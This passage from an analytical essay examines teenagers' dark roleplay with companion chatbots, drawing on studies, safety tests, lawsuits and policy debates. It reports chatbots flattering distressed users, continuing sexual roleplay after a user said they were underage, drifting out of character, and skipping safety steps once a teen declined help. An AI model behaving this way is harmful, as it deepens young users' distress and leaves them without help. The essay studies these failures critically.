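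The reasons for stopping are more informative. Some teenagers realised that their use was harming them. In 18 posts, teenagers described using the app less after making friends, starting a relationship or getting busier offline. The chatbot seems to have filled a gap in their lives, and they lost interest when they found something better. Another 17 posts mentioned censorship. One was by a teenager who had spent more than ten hours a day on the app and enjoyed it less after the company restricted violent content, among other things. Dark material was evidently part of the attraction, but the teenager did not say whether they felt better without it.

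The other Drexel study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), is much larger and covers roleplay in more detail. The researchers narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that seemed to come from teenagers, and took 17,053 quotations from them. Software grouped similar quotations, and two of the researchers interpreted the groups. One theme, based on 664 posts, concerns the effects of roleplay on identity, memory and emotional life.

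Some of these users described the benefits that defenders of dark roleplay hope for. One approached painful experiences through fictional scenarios because the distance made them easier to process. Another found it easier to portray panic in a scene than to explain it to someone. A third said that starting a new story sometimes helped them understand a problem in their everyday life. These accounts fit the research on self-distancing, and they involve more than venting because the users were trying to make sense of their experiences.

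Other users lost that distance. One sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in real life or in a chat. Another noticed that the characters they often played were changing their own behavior, and a third was becoming more like their characters than they liked. This might be welcome for someone who plays a brave or sociable character, but it would be worrying for someone who spends every night playing a person who deserves to suffer.

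The chatbot could also steer the story against the user's wishes. One user set up a character as a parent, and the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Another told a character that they were underage, but the sexual language and unwanted touching of their persona continued. Some users had to rewrite the chatbot's messages to make it stop. A user who re-enters a painful scene to gain some power over it could instead find that refusing has no effect, which for a victim of abuse would repeat part of the abuse. In rescripting, a therapist is responsible for preventing this.

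Users also could not count on the story being available. One had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable, and another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality. This kind of distress comes from the activity that was supposed to ease distress, so it is closer to entrenchment than feeling sad after a sad story is. But a single panic attack does not show that someone's distress has lasted longer or grown overall.

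Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to infer users' ages from clues such as references to school or parents. They did not verify the ages, so some users may have been adults. The search again favoured posts about attachment and distress, and the instructions for choosing quotations gave priority to dependence. The 664 posts therefore can't show whether roleplay helps more users than it harms. The researchers also paraphrased the posts to protect users' privacy, so the accounts are not in the users' own words.

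The fan community that Blake and colleagues studied described the same service more positively. This is unsurprising, because Blake and colleagues read introductions and feature requests, while the Drexel researchers searched for people who wanted to stop. The same teenager could easily have posted in both places.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. The one he talked to most was based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the service, along with its founders and Google.

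Garcia's complaint quoted chats in which the character and her son's persona played out a romantic story, and in which he told the character about suicidal thoughts. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and make young users dependent, that the chats had exposed her son to sexual material, and that the service had failed to protect him when he was in danger.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

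The chats show that a boy in serious distress brought it into an ongoing roleplay, which then continued, but they can't show what would have happened if he had never opened the app. The story may have made him more desperate, or he may have turned to it because he was desperate, or both. But when a child's life may be at risk, a company does not need to know which is true before it decides how a character should respond to a mention of suicide.

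## Whether the evidence carries over to chatbots

Research on brooding suggests that dark roleplay will entrench distress, while research on trauma therapy suggests that it could relieve distress. Almost none of that research involved chatbots, so both predictions depend on assumptions about what happens when a chatbot co-writes the story.

### The two arguments

The argument for entrenchment is:

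1. Expressing distress while dwelling on its cause sustains the distress.
2. Dark roleplay is a way of expressing distress while dwelling on its cause.
3. Something usually interrupts people who do this, and a chatbot removes the interruption.
4. Repeated dark roleplay therefore entrenches distress.

The argument for relief is:

1. Returning to a painful scene reduces distress when the return has a structure: a goal, a guide, limits and an ending.
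2. Roleplay lets a young person return to a painful scene while controlling what happens.
3. The user or the system can supply the structure.
4. Dark roleplay can therefore relieve distress.

Both conclusions could be true. Perhaps most distressed teenagers replay painful scenes without structure and get worse, while a few add structure themselves and get better.

### When a story becomes brooding

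Expressing distress doesn't always sustain it. Brooding worsens a low mood within minutes and predicts later depression, but reflection does neither, and hitting things has no clear average effect on anger. The argument that dark roleplay entrenches distress therefore holds only if the roleplay involves brooding.

Much of the evidence probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a roleplay platform modelled on Character.AI, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and had 102 adults chat with its characters every day for a week. The researchers used software to flag risky exchanges and checked the results by hand. Among the 57 participants with little depression, loneliness or social anxiety, 24% of exchanges were risky, mostly because of violence or harassment, compared with 12% or less in each of the three more distressed groups. The flagging was crude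 (a remark about "fat cats" counted as harassment), but the results don't support the idea that people write violent stories mainly because they are distressed.

### Agreeable characters

A friend who has heard the same complaint ten times may disagree, change the subject or ask what the other person plans to do about it. A chatbot could do the same, but it usually agrees.

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It arises partly because companies train their models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes research in which an AI that fully affirmed people's opinions made them less willing to repair their relationships and more trusting of the AI. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models was most severe when users wanted personal validation.

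Companion apps show the same tendency. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, a popular companion app, with simulated users who had conditions such as depression and PTSD. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 90.9% supported or echoed the user, and 1.4% refused something or set a boundary. Replika told one user who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else." When a user with PTSD asked to re-enact a trauma, it agreed at once and asked what to do first, whereas a therapist would have spent at least one session preparing.

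The researchers judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, and 35.7% of Character.AI's in a repeat of the test. They designed the scenarios to be risky, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chats. The simulated users also did not represent teenagers in particular.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models responded to simulated users in growing distress, with and without delusions. The models recognised distress about equally well in both cases, but some were much less likely to suggest help when the user was deluded. This failure was associated with accepting the user's premises over many turns, not with sympathy for the user's feelings, so kindness may not be the problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% to 61% for the four open models.

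Fiction is different, because the user knows the story is invented and a good roleplay partner is supposed to accept its premises. But this acceptance also makes the finding worrying for dark roleplay. If the premise is that everyone eventually abandons the heroine, a cooperative model will write scenes in which they do. Those scenes give a teenager who believes the same about themselves no reason to doubt it.

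### Characters that drift

An agreeable model doesn't always produce the character the user asked for, and some characters on Character.AI start romances uninvited. When one user in Blake and colleagues' study roleplayed sibling relationships, the characters kept insisting that the user's persona was adopted so that a romance could begin. Blake and colleagues suggest that the model favours romance because of its training data or the company's instructions, and that it stops following the character's description.

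Chatbots playing cruel characters can drift towards kindness. Ma and colleagues quote a user who had to write a summary every four messages to remind a character that it was "not supposed to be nice".

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The replies gradually lost the character's style and knowledge and came to resemble the model's ordinary replies. The researchers suggest this happens because the character's description makes up less of the text as the conversation grows, and so has less influence. Larger models drifted less, and *PersonaArena* (2026) likewise found that stronger models such as GPT-5.1 were better at staying in character.

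As the models slipped out of character, they refused unsafe requests more often. In conversations about the character's life, which are closest to roleplay, they also refused harmless requests more often. A long story may therefore become safer in one respect but more frustrating to write.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found drift in the opposite direction. Models that started as ordinary assistants moved away from that role when simulated users worked through emotional problems, even though nobody was trying to make the models misbehave. A dark story based on the user's own troubles combines a fictional character with an emotional conversation, so neither study predicts which way the model will drift.

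Either kind of drift weakens the claim that roleplay gives a young person control, because users can edit or regenerate a bad reply only after reading it. Parents and experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) worried that a character that drifts from its role might respond insensitively to a young person in distress.

### Long conversations without an ending

Longer conversations with chatbots are more often unsafe. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) gave ten models companion characters to play in 1,300 scenarios. The simulated users were instructed to press for harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. On average, 9.8% of conversations with one reply were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of those with seven. Averaged over all lengths, the rate ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B, so the choice of model matters at least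 as much as the length.

The rise could occur even if safeguards don't weaken during a conversation, because seven replies give a model seven chances to fail. Of the seven-reply conversations that became unsafe, 16.4% did so at the first reply and only 15.9% at the sixth or seventh. If every reply carried the same risk, those shares would be about 14.3% and 28.6%. Later replies were apparently no riskier than early ones, perhaps because the scenarios most likely to cause a failure had already caused one.

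How hard the user pushes also matters. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng (2026) tested three models in long conversations about mental health. The models crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the simulated user followed a fixed script, and after 4.64 turns when the user adapted to their replies. Deng and colleagues' participants were not trying to make a model fail, and their risky exchanges became less common over the week. Violence fell from about 11.6% of exchanges on the first day to 8.8% on the seventh.

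Chatbot roleplay has no built-in ending, and this is the strongest support for the claim that a chatbot removes what usually interrupts brooding. The character is available at any hour. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports that chatbots also tend to end their replies by inviting the user to continue, whereas therapists are willing to challenge a one-sided account. The table compares a chatbot with a friend, a therapist and a novel.

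| | Chatbot character | Friend | Therapist | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The user, if anyone | Either friend, often nobody | Therapist and patient together | The author sets the plot, and readers have their own reasons for reading |
| Who can challenge the user's view | The character, but it usually agrees | The friend, though many offer only sympathy | The therapist, as part of the job | Nobody directly, though the plot may suggest another view |
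| What ends it | The user stops, or a time limit cuts in | Tiredness, other plans or boredom | The end of the session, and later of the treatment | The last page |
| Who notices harm | Sometimes an automated filter | The friend, if they are paying attention | The therapist, who asks about symptoms | Nobody, unless someone sees the reader's distress |

A chatbot combines weaknesses that usually occur separately. Like a novel, it can't notice harm, but a novel ends and doesn't change to suit a reader's gloomiest beliefs. A friend may be as uncritical as a chatbot but eventually wants to talk about something else. School, parents and other activities still interrupt a teenager's chatbot use.

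Even so, the conclusion that repeated dark roleplay entrenches distress is too general. It is plausible for a distressed user who broods over the same scene with an agreeable character, but there is little evidence from actual users. In Deng and colleagues' study, depression scores fell during the week of roleplay in the two groups that had started out more depressed, but without a comparison group the study can't show that the roleplay caused the fall. In one of these, a group of ten, scores rose again during a week without the characters. Deng and colleagues treat this as a rebound, but the test statistic they give (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the 0.040 they report, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

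### Tests with simulated teenagers

In 2025, researchers from Common Sense Media and Stanford posed as teenagers and talked to Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* reports that they easily elicited inappropriate conversations about sex, self-harm, violence and drugs. One supposed teenager said she was hearing voices, then said she was thinking of going out into the woods. The companion replied that a trip for the two of them sounded like a fun adventure. These examples don't show how often an ordinary teenager would have such a conversation.

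A study by the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues, published that October, tested 25 popular chatbots in 75 conversations with simulated teenagers who needed help with self-harm, sexual assault or drug use. According to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini failed to refer the teenager to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots, including Character.AI, did worse on all five measures, which included empathy and recognising when a person needed professional help.

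The largest and newest test is *SAFE-Teen*, by Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), which twelve clinicians helped design. A language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including recent GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek models. The researchers ran every scenario with and without added instructions that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romantic roleplay and discourage emotional dependence.

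| Type of failure | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 safety criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

Each scenario had about nine versions, in which the teenager behaved differently, and a chatbot failed the scenario if it failed any version, so 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. Without the instructions, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

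Failures on emotional dependence also rose when the teenager turned down outside help, by 17.6 percentage points without the instructions but only 1.6 points with them. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and there the usual explanation for skipping a safety step was that the teenager had refused help. A model that defers to the user may therefore do least for teenagers who have nobody else to tell.

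Recent models still fail often, but these tests can't measure how much chatbots have improved since 2025 because their scenarios and scoring differ from those of earlier tests. Character.AI also no longer offers minors the open-ended chats that researchers tested in 2025. Mock and colleagues tested models directly, not companion apps, and their simulated teenagers spoke as themselves rather than through a character in a story.

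### Whether anyone supplies the structure

The argument that dark roleplay relieves distress starts from good evidence that returning to a painful memory can help adolescents, but that evidence comes only from treatment with a trained adult.

A user can supply some of the structure. A teenager might decide beforehand to end the scene when the heroine reaches her aunt's house, and then text a friend. This requires thinking clearly, and in imagery rescripting many patients with severe problems at first needed a therapist's help to change the scene. The users who could benefit most are therefore probably the least able to guide themselves.

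Choosing a character called a therapist doesn't solve this. The Consumer Federation of America's *No License Required* (2026) found weak safeguards and sycophancy in conversations with five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI.

A company could build more of the structure into the system. Mock and colleagues found that a short set of instructions can greatly reduce some failures. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes a roleplay mode that clearly separates the fictional character from the user's ordinary AI companion, which returns afterwards to help the user reflect. This would give the roleplay a goal and an ending, though the proposal is for practising social skills, not revisiting trauma. The user would still lack a guide who reliably notices harm, since instructions did not improve the chatbots' responses to indirect signs of suicide risk.

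The argument for relief therefore supports only the claim that dark roleplay could relieve distress if someone supplied the structure. Current chatbots seldom supply it unprompted.

### Four cases

A teenager standing up to a bully character resembles avatar therapy, in which patients practise answering a hostile voice. One popular bully character, Alice the Bully, had more than 316 million chats, and a 15-year-old in Blake and colleagues' study found her through a video about "putting Alice the Bully in her place". In Deng and colleagues' study, average mood rose in all four groups after short chats with challenging or hostile characters, though the rise in two of the groups could be due to chance.

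One person interviewed for the same study had gone to a character to vent, but its harsh replies "fueled" their anger. They kept thinking about the character afterwards, and it made them blunter with people who crossed a line. No therapist controls a chatbot bully, and it may stay vicious or turn friendly for reasons unrelated to the user. The roleplay is more likely to relieve distress if the teenager comes away with something to say at school, and more likely to entrench it if they come away with only new insults to remember.

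A teenager who replays the same abandonment every night fits the argument for entrenchment much better. One young user described a character as "very angst, hurt, no comfort kind of thing". If the story repeats something that happened to the user, they are dwelling on the cause of their distress, and nothing in the scene offers a different way to see it. An agreeable model makes this worse by following the instruction to withhold comfort. If it becomes kinder anyway, it might interrupt the brooding, but the user can tell it to stop. The habit would be more worrying if the scene never changed and the user felt worse the next day, or if they could not skip a night.

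Neither argument applies well to a teenager who torments characters for fun and brings no distress to the story. Such a teenager might still practise cruelty, but that is a separate concern and needs different evidence. These teenagers are also hard to recognise from outside. One young user asked for gore to "escape from reality", which could mean ordinary escapism or a miserable home, and the story would look much the same either way.

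Consoling a traumatised character, such as the gentle soldier who came back from war hating himself, is the most promising of the four. The user looks at the suffering from outside, as people do in self-distancing, and has to think of something helpful to say. If the soldier stands in for the user, the user may find an answer to their own self-blame. The benefit depends partly on how the model writes the soldier, because one who rejects every kindness could teach a despairing user that nothing helps.

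A teenager who gives the soldier their own suicidal thoughts is also disclosing them indirectly, and the chatbot may miss the disclosure. In Mock and colleagues' test, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk about half the time, even when the teenager was speaking as themselves. In a story, a chatbot may be even more likely to attribute the despair to the soldier and continue the scene.

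## Whether minors should be offered dark roleplay

A chatbot can miss a teenager's despair when it appears in a story, so companies and governments have to decide whether minors should have access to dark roleplay. Some would exclude minors from all open-ended roleplay, while others would bar only dark themes. Blake and colleagues want companies to judge a story by what the user wants from it. Some clinicians and lawmakers would have professionals supervise anything resembling therapy.

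### Excluding minors

According to Fortune (2025), Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, though they could still make things like videos and stories with its characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users.

The company was facing several lawsuits by then. Besides Sewell Setzer's mother, the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta had sued it over her suicide. Parvez reports in *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens* that they alleged Juliana had told a character almost daily about thoughts of self-harm, and that it had validated her despair without responding to explicit warning signs.

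As well as bad content, Character.AI cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is the best argument for excluding minors, because a filter can remove a gory sentence but can't give a story an ending or make an agreeable character challenge a user's belief that everyone will leave them.

Common Sense Media also concludes that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots, according to Hwb, a Welsh government website. In its review of Character.AI, Common Sense Media accepts that the service may ease loneliness but considers the evidence shaky.

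Excluding minors from dark roleplay takes something from all of them to protect some. Blake and colleagues call banning "a reaction to bad design" and say it won't produce safer products. One teenager in their study wrote a saga as long as three books through conversations with characters, and others said the roleplay had improved their writing. Contented users like these can turn to fan fiction or Dungeons & Dragons with friends, but an isolated teenager may find the chatbot harder to replace.

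Losing access may also cause distress. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some young people might harm themselves when the ban took effect and asked the state to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The Reddit user's panic attack when the site was unavailable suggests that Halpern's worry is reasonable. Character.AI responded by phasing in the ban, first limiting daily chat time (to two hours, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner), and by giving users lists of other teen forums and mental health resources. This made the change less sudden, but teenagers who had relied on a character to get through bad nights still needed another way to get through them.

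Exclusion also works only if the company knows which users are minors. Hwb notes that users had only to enter a date of birth and could easily give a false one. Character.AI introduced new age checks, and Parvez reports that users whose age it could not confirm had to verify it through Persona, an outside service. The campaign group ParentsTogether welcomed the ban but said the company had not made clear how it would enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar questions about age verification.

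Whether excluding teenagers helps them may depend on what they do next. They might return with a false age, move to a service with weaker safeguards or find something better to do. Some teenagers in the Reddit studies used Character.AI less after it restricted violent content, so not everyone looks for a replacement. But if most distressed users moved to a worse service, exclusion would protect the company more than the teenagers.

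### Barring dark themes

OpenAI lets minors use ChatGPT but restricts some kinds of roleplay. In an October 2025 document, it said that the under-18 version reduces graphic content and "sexual, romantic or violent roleplay". That December, it updated its rules for how its models should treat teenagers and listed areas where the model takes extra care, including self-harm, romantic or sexualised roleplay, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the rules.

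In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate service for minors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the service automatically includes anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI also publishes safety policies that other developers can use to screen conversations, including one for romantic or violent roleplay.

The main advantage of restricting themes is that it is practical. Software can detect a stabbing in a story more easily than it can infer a user's reason for writing about one. Parents already understand similar restrictions from age ratings for films and games. Young users can still have comic stories, adventures and comforting characters.

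But the theme of a story is a poor guide to whether it does harm. Blake and colleagues report that Character.AI's filters flagged slapstick punching and vomiting, although many of the same teenagers enjoyed violent games and cartoons. They also describe research in which classifiers built by the AI company Anthropic often mislabelled Dungeons & Dragons roleplay as harmful. A strict ban could stop a teenager from consoling a fictional traumatised soldier, which may be one of the more helpful kinds of dark roleplay. A violence filter could also miss a teenager who replays a rejection at the lunch table every night.

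Supporters of content rules can reply that no age rating catches every harm, and that a teenager who is refused a gory scene can find another in a novel or a game. That reply is fair for gore but weaker for grief or family trouble, which a teenager may have few other places to explore. The research on suicide in fiction also suggests that it matters how a story treats its subject, so a rule against graphic detail is easier to defend than a rule against the subject itself.

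A company must also make its rules work. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media gave the product that rating after tests found failures in five key areas. *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that later the same month, OpenAI announced it would narrow its answers to teenagers about weapons, even in chats that seem harmless, and limit reconstructions of past mass attacks. Rules strict enough to catch dangerous requests disguised as fiction will probably also catch some innocent fiction.

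### Judging by intent

Blake and colleagues would match safeguards to the user's intent, whereas a filter that looks only at content has to treat similar stories alike. Someone looking for comfort might get mood checks and timed breaks, while someone writing an adventure would have more freedom. Someone working through a real event would get time to reflect and a link to human support. They also suggest labels, like film ratings, for characters with extreme emotional traits.

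This proposal fits the evidence better than a ban on themes. Whether a teenager broods or comes to see an event differently probably matters more than how dark the story is. But companies may not be able to judge intent reliably. Blake and colleagues themselves ask how a system could tell healthy boundary-testing from worrying behaviour when a user may switch between the two in a single conversation. Teenagers may not know their own intent, and some would soon learn which answer gives them the most freedom.

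A company could partly avoid this problem by tracking what users do over time. It can notice that a teenager has replayed an abandonment scene for 20 nights, staying up later each time, without knowing why they chose it. But this requires keeping a record of the teenager's behaviour, possibly including the moments when they were most distressed.

### Who ends up with the records

A company that holds such records can go bankrupt. Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (12 October 2026) that it had entered Chapter 11, an American procedure that lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its sale. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties.

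In *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, Hong (2026) reports that the sale was to cover more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. It would also have included location-related data and the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. So a stranger could have obtained a score meant to help protect a troubled user. The terms of the first bid, for $10 million, did not restrict how the buyer could use the data or pass it on.

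The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They also argued that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require.

The final terms are better for minors. The same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million and plans to keep the service running. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

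Those terms may still leave gaps. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult would presumably be treated as an adult. The terms also may not cover chats that a user who is now 18 wrote at 15, although the states asked in their filing for protection of chats that users wrote as minors.

The buyer will also get Character.AI's models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have built them from data it had no legal right to collect, and that the court should settle this before any sale. He also describes a therapist character that told a tester anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

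A company could still judge by intent, since it could analyse a chat and promptly delete the results. Deletion becomes more important the more closely the company monitors chats for distress.

### What parents and experts would allow

For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, researchers interviewed eight American parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Each read excerpts, usually four, from a set of 253 Character.AI chat logs donated by 11 users aged 13 to 21. The participants explained what worried them, what seemed useful and when somebody should step in.

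Romantic roleplay divided participants most. Twelve would allow it under some conditions, while six considered it unacceptable for anyone under 18. (The researchers count nine parents in these groups but list only eight in the main study, so at least one count is wrong.) Those who would allow it saw a chance to rehearse relationships at low risk, but opponents feared that agreeable characters would teach unrealistic expectations or make a predator's approaches seem normal. Participants were in strong agreement that sexually explicit roleplay is inappropriate for all minors.

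For fictional characters in general, many participants thought in terms of film ratings. One said a 16-year-old son would not be having an "explicit violent conversation" with the killer from the *Halloween* films. Participants also worried that teenagers who were curious about a violent character might come to sympathize with him, and that a story could upset users who had experienced trauma or bullying.

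When judging risk, parents tended to react to a single event, so one mention of self-harm could lead them to consider a whole conversation high-risk. Experts looked for patterns, such as repeated mentions or growing dependence. Parents and experts also disagreed about when a company should alert parents. Experts generally favored alerts only in a crisis, because teenagers who expect their parents to read everything may stop confiding. Many parents also wanted to hear about subjects like drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted to know about even "the most minor conversation".

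Both groups preferred rules that each family could adjust over a single rule for everyone. They also wanted alerts to explain the context and suggest how to talk to the child, which would help parents who might otherwise panic or punish. Adjustable rules could suit families who disagree about kissing scenes. They would help less when a teenager is writing about violence at home, because the person choosing the settings may be the one causing the distress.

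The interviews show how thoughtful adults reason about these policies, but not which policy protects teenagers. The sample was small and entirely American, and the researchers interviewed no adolescents about them. Short excerpts also suit the parents' way of judging better than that of the experts, who look for patterns that may be visible only over weeks of chats.

### Keeping it within supervised care

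Another option is to allow a chatbot to re-enact a minor's painful experiences only under a professional's supervision. This option has the most direct research support, since adolescents have been helped by returning to a traumatic memory in treatment with a trained guide. The AI-powered avatars that Garety and colleagues planned for adults who hear voices would fit this approach.

Some American states have adopted a similar principle for therapy, though not for fiction. Parvez reports that in 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from holding therapeutic conversations, writing treatment plans or diagnosing emotional states without oversight from a licensed professional. Nevada barred behavioural health providers from using AI tools that work as therapists. Utah's lighter rules require AI mental health tools to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and restrict how companies use and share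 sensitive data.

It is unclear how rules like these would apply to a teenager re-enacting abuse with a character the company presents as entertainment. The company could say it offers stories rather than treatment, even if the teenager uses them as treatment. In March 2025, North Carolina lawmakers proposed a broader bill that covered "therapy-like" conversations. It would have required a state licence and proof that the tool works, and restricted the tool's use with minors.

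Supporters of supervision also point to responsibility. Benjamin Buck, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told Parvez that clinicians are answerable for what they do, whereas AI can sound caring without taking on the obligations of care. At a Food and Drug Administration meeting in November 2025, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research urged the agency to require randomised trials of any AI tool offered as a mental health treatment.

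But many teenagers can't get supervised care or don't want it. Parvez interviewed a 20-year-old who had started confiding in AI at 17 because it was free and didn't judge her. In the RAND survey, most young people who had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings had told nobody, and some might give up the help if an adult had to know. But the 20-year-old had also stopped talking about her problems to the people she used to be close to, which supports the case for supervision.

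Nurses delivered prolonged exposure in South African schools, which showed that supervision doesn't always require a specialist. Perhaps a school counsellor with expert backing could oversee a planned roleplay, but researchers would have to test that.

A story about a mafia boss does not need a counsellor either. Limiting the rule to re-enactments of the user's own trauma would exempt such stories, but the company would again have to work out which stories are based on real events.

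### Deciding which mistakes to accept

Any rule that treats distressed users differently depends on identifying them, which is hard. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 minors use dark roleplay and 100 of them are in serious distress. A detector catches 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It would flag 170 minors, 90 of whom are not in serious distress, and miss 20 who are.

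Among 1,000 minors, 100 of whom are in distress, the detector flags 80 who are in distress and 90 who are not, and it misses the other 20 in distress. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the detector correctly clears 90% of the minors who are not in distress, because that group is so much larger. If only 10 of the 1,000 were in distress, the detector would flag 107 minors, of whom only 8 would be in distress.

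Whether this detector is good enough depends on how bad each mistake is. Count the harm of taking roleplay away from one contented minor as 1. Let M be the average harm of leaving one distressed minor in the roleplay without help. Assume for now that flagged minors lose access and get help, and that exclusion ends the harm to everyone in distress. The total harm is then:

- 100M if the company allows everyone
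- 20M + 90 if it uses the detector
- 900 if it excludes everyone

The company could also make the detector more cautious, so that it catches 95 of the 100 distressed minors but wrongly flags 360 of the others. The total harm would then be 5M + 360. The table compares the four policies.

| Policy | M = 1 | M = 10 | M = 50 | M = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everyone | **100** | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
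| Original detector | 110 | **290** | 1,090 | 4,090 |
| More cautious detector | 365 | 410 | **610** | 1,360 |
| Exclude everyone | 900 | 900 | 900 | **900** |

(Bold marks the policy with the least harm.)

Each policy is best for some value of M, so people who agree on every fact about the detector can still disagree about which one to choose. The parents in the interview study, who wanted to hear about more situations, seem to give M a high value. The experts may worry about missed distress just as much but see more harm in a false alarm, since it can lose a teenager's trust.

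M is an average across all the distressed minors whom the detector misses. Someone who thinks of a missed suicide will naturally set M very high and choose exclusion, but many of these minors may come to much less harm. Some might even find relief in the roleplay, which would lower M and also mean that taking it away does harm.

The calculation also overstates the case for exclusion if some distressed minors move elsewhere. Suppose 30% of those who lose access, whether through exclusion or a flag, find something equally harmful and get no help. The total loss is then 900 + 30M under exclusion and 90 + 44M with the original detector. Exclusion is better only when M exceeds about 58, compared with about 40 before.

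A company can also reduce the harm of a false alarm. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it treats them as under 18 and lets adults verify their age to regain full access. The opposite error is less likely to be corrected, because a minor mistaken for an adult has little reason to complain. Similarly, a company could respond to a flag with a pause and a question instead of a ban.

Suppose this cuts the harm of each false alarm from 1 to 0.1 and helps distressed minors just as much. If nobody moves elsewhere, as originally assumed, the more cautious detector would be the best of the four policies when M is between about 2 and 173.

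This would justify offering dark roleplay to minors only if the detector works and the response helps, and neither is safe to assume. A catch rate of 80% may be too high an estimate, given how often the chatbots in Mock and colleagues' test mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk. If the detector is that poor, excluding minors from open-ended dark roleplay is easier to defend, particularly on companion apps where no human would notice what the software missed.

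## How a chatbot should behave in a dark story

If a company lets a chatbot continue some dark fiction with minors, each reply can make a sad scene more hopeless or give the user something to do in it. The chatbot may also have to stop the story at some point because the user's sadness is real. Researchers have tested only a few of the behaviours that might help, and none of them in dark roleplay with adolescents.

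### A scene in the canteen

Imagine a 15-year-old girl who mentions to a chatbot that her three closest friends have been leaving her out all week, then starts a story about "fake friends". Her character, Mara, carries a tray to her friends' usual table. The friends stop talking, and one of them puts a bag on the empty chair.

A chatbot could keep her dwelling on what happened by giving her more of the same. In its reply, the friends laugh, and the one with the bag tells Mara they never liked her. The narrator remarks that people always leave Mara in the end, then asks what she does as the laughter follows her out. This may be good writing, but the chatbot has invented an insult that nobody used at school and presented the girl's worst conclusion as fact. Its final question also invites her to continue the scene.

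The chatbot would avoid that if it refused to write about bullying and gave her a helpline number. But she hasn't asked for anything dangerous or said she is in crisis. If she is refused, she may leave out the remark about her real friends next time, which would make distress harder to spot.

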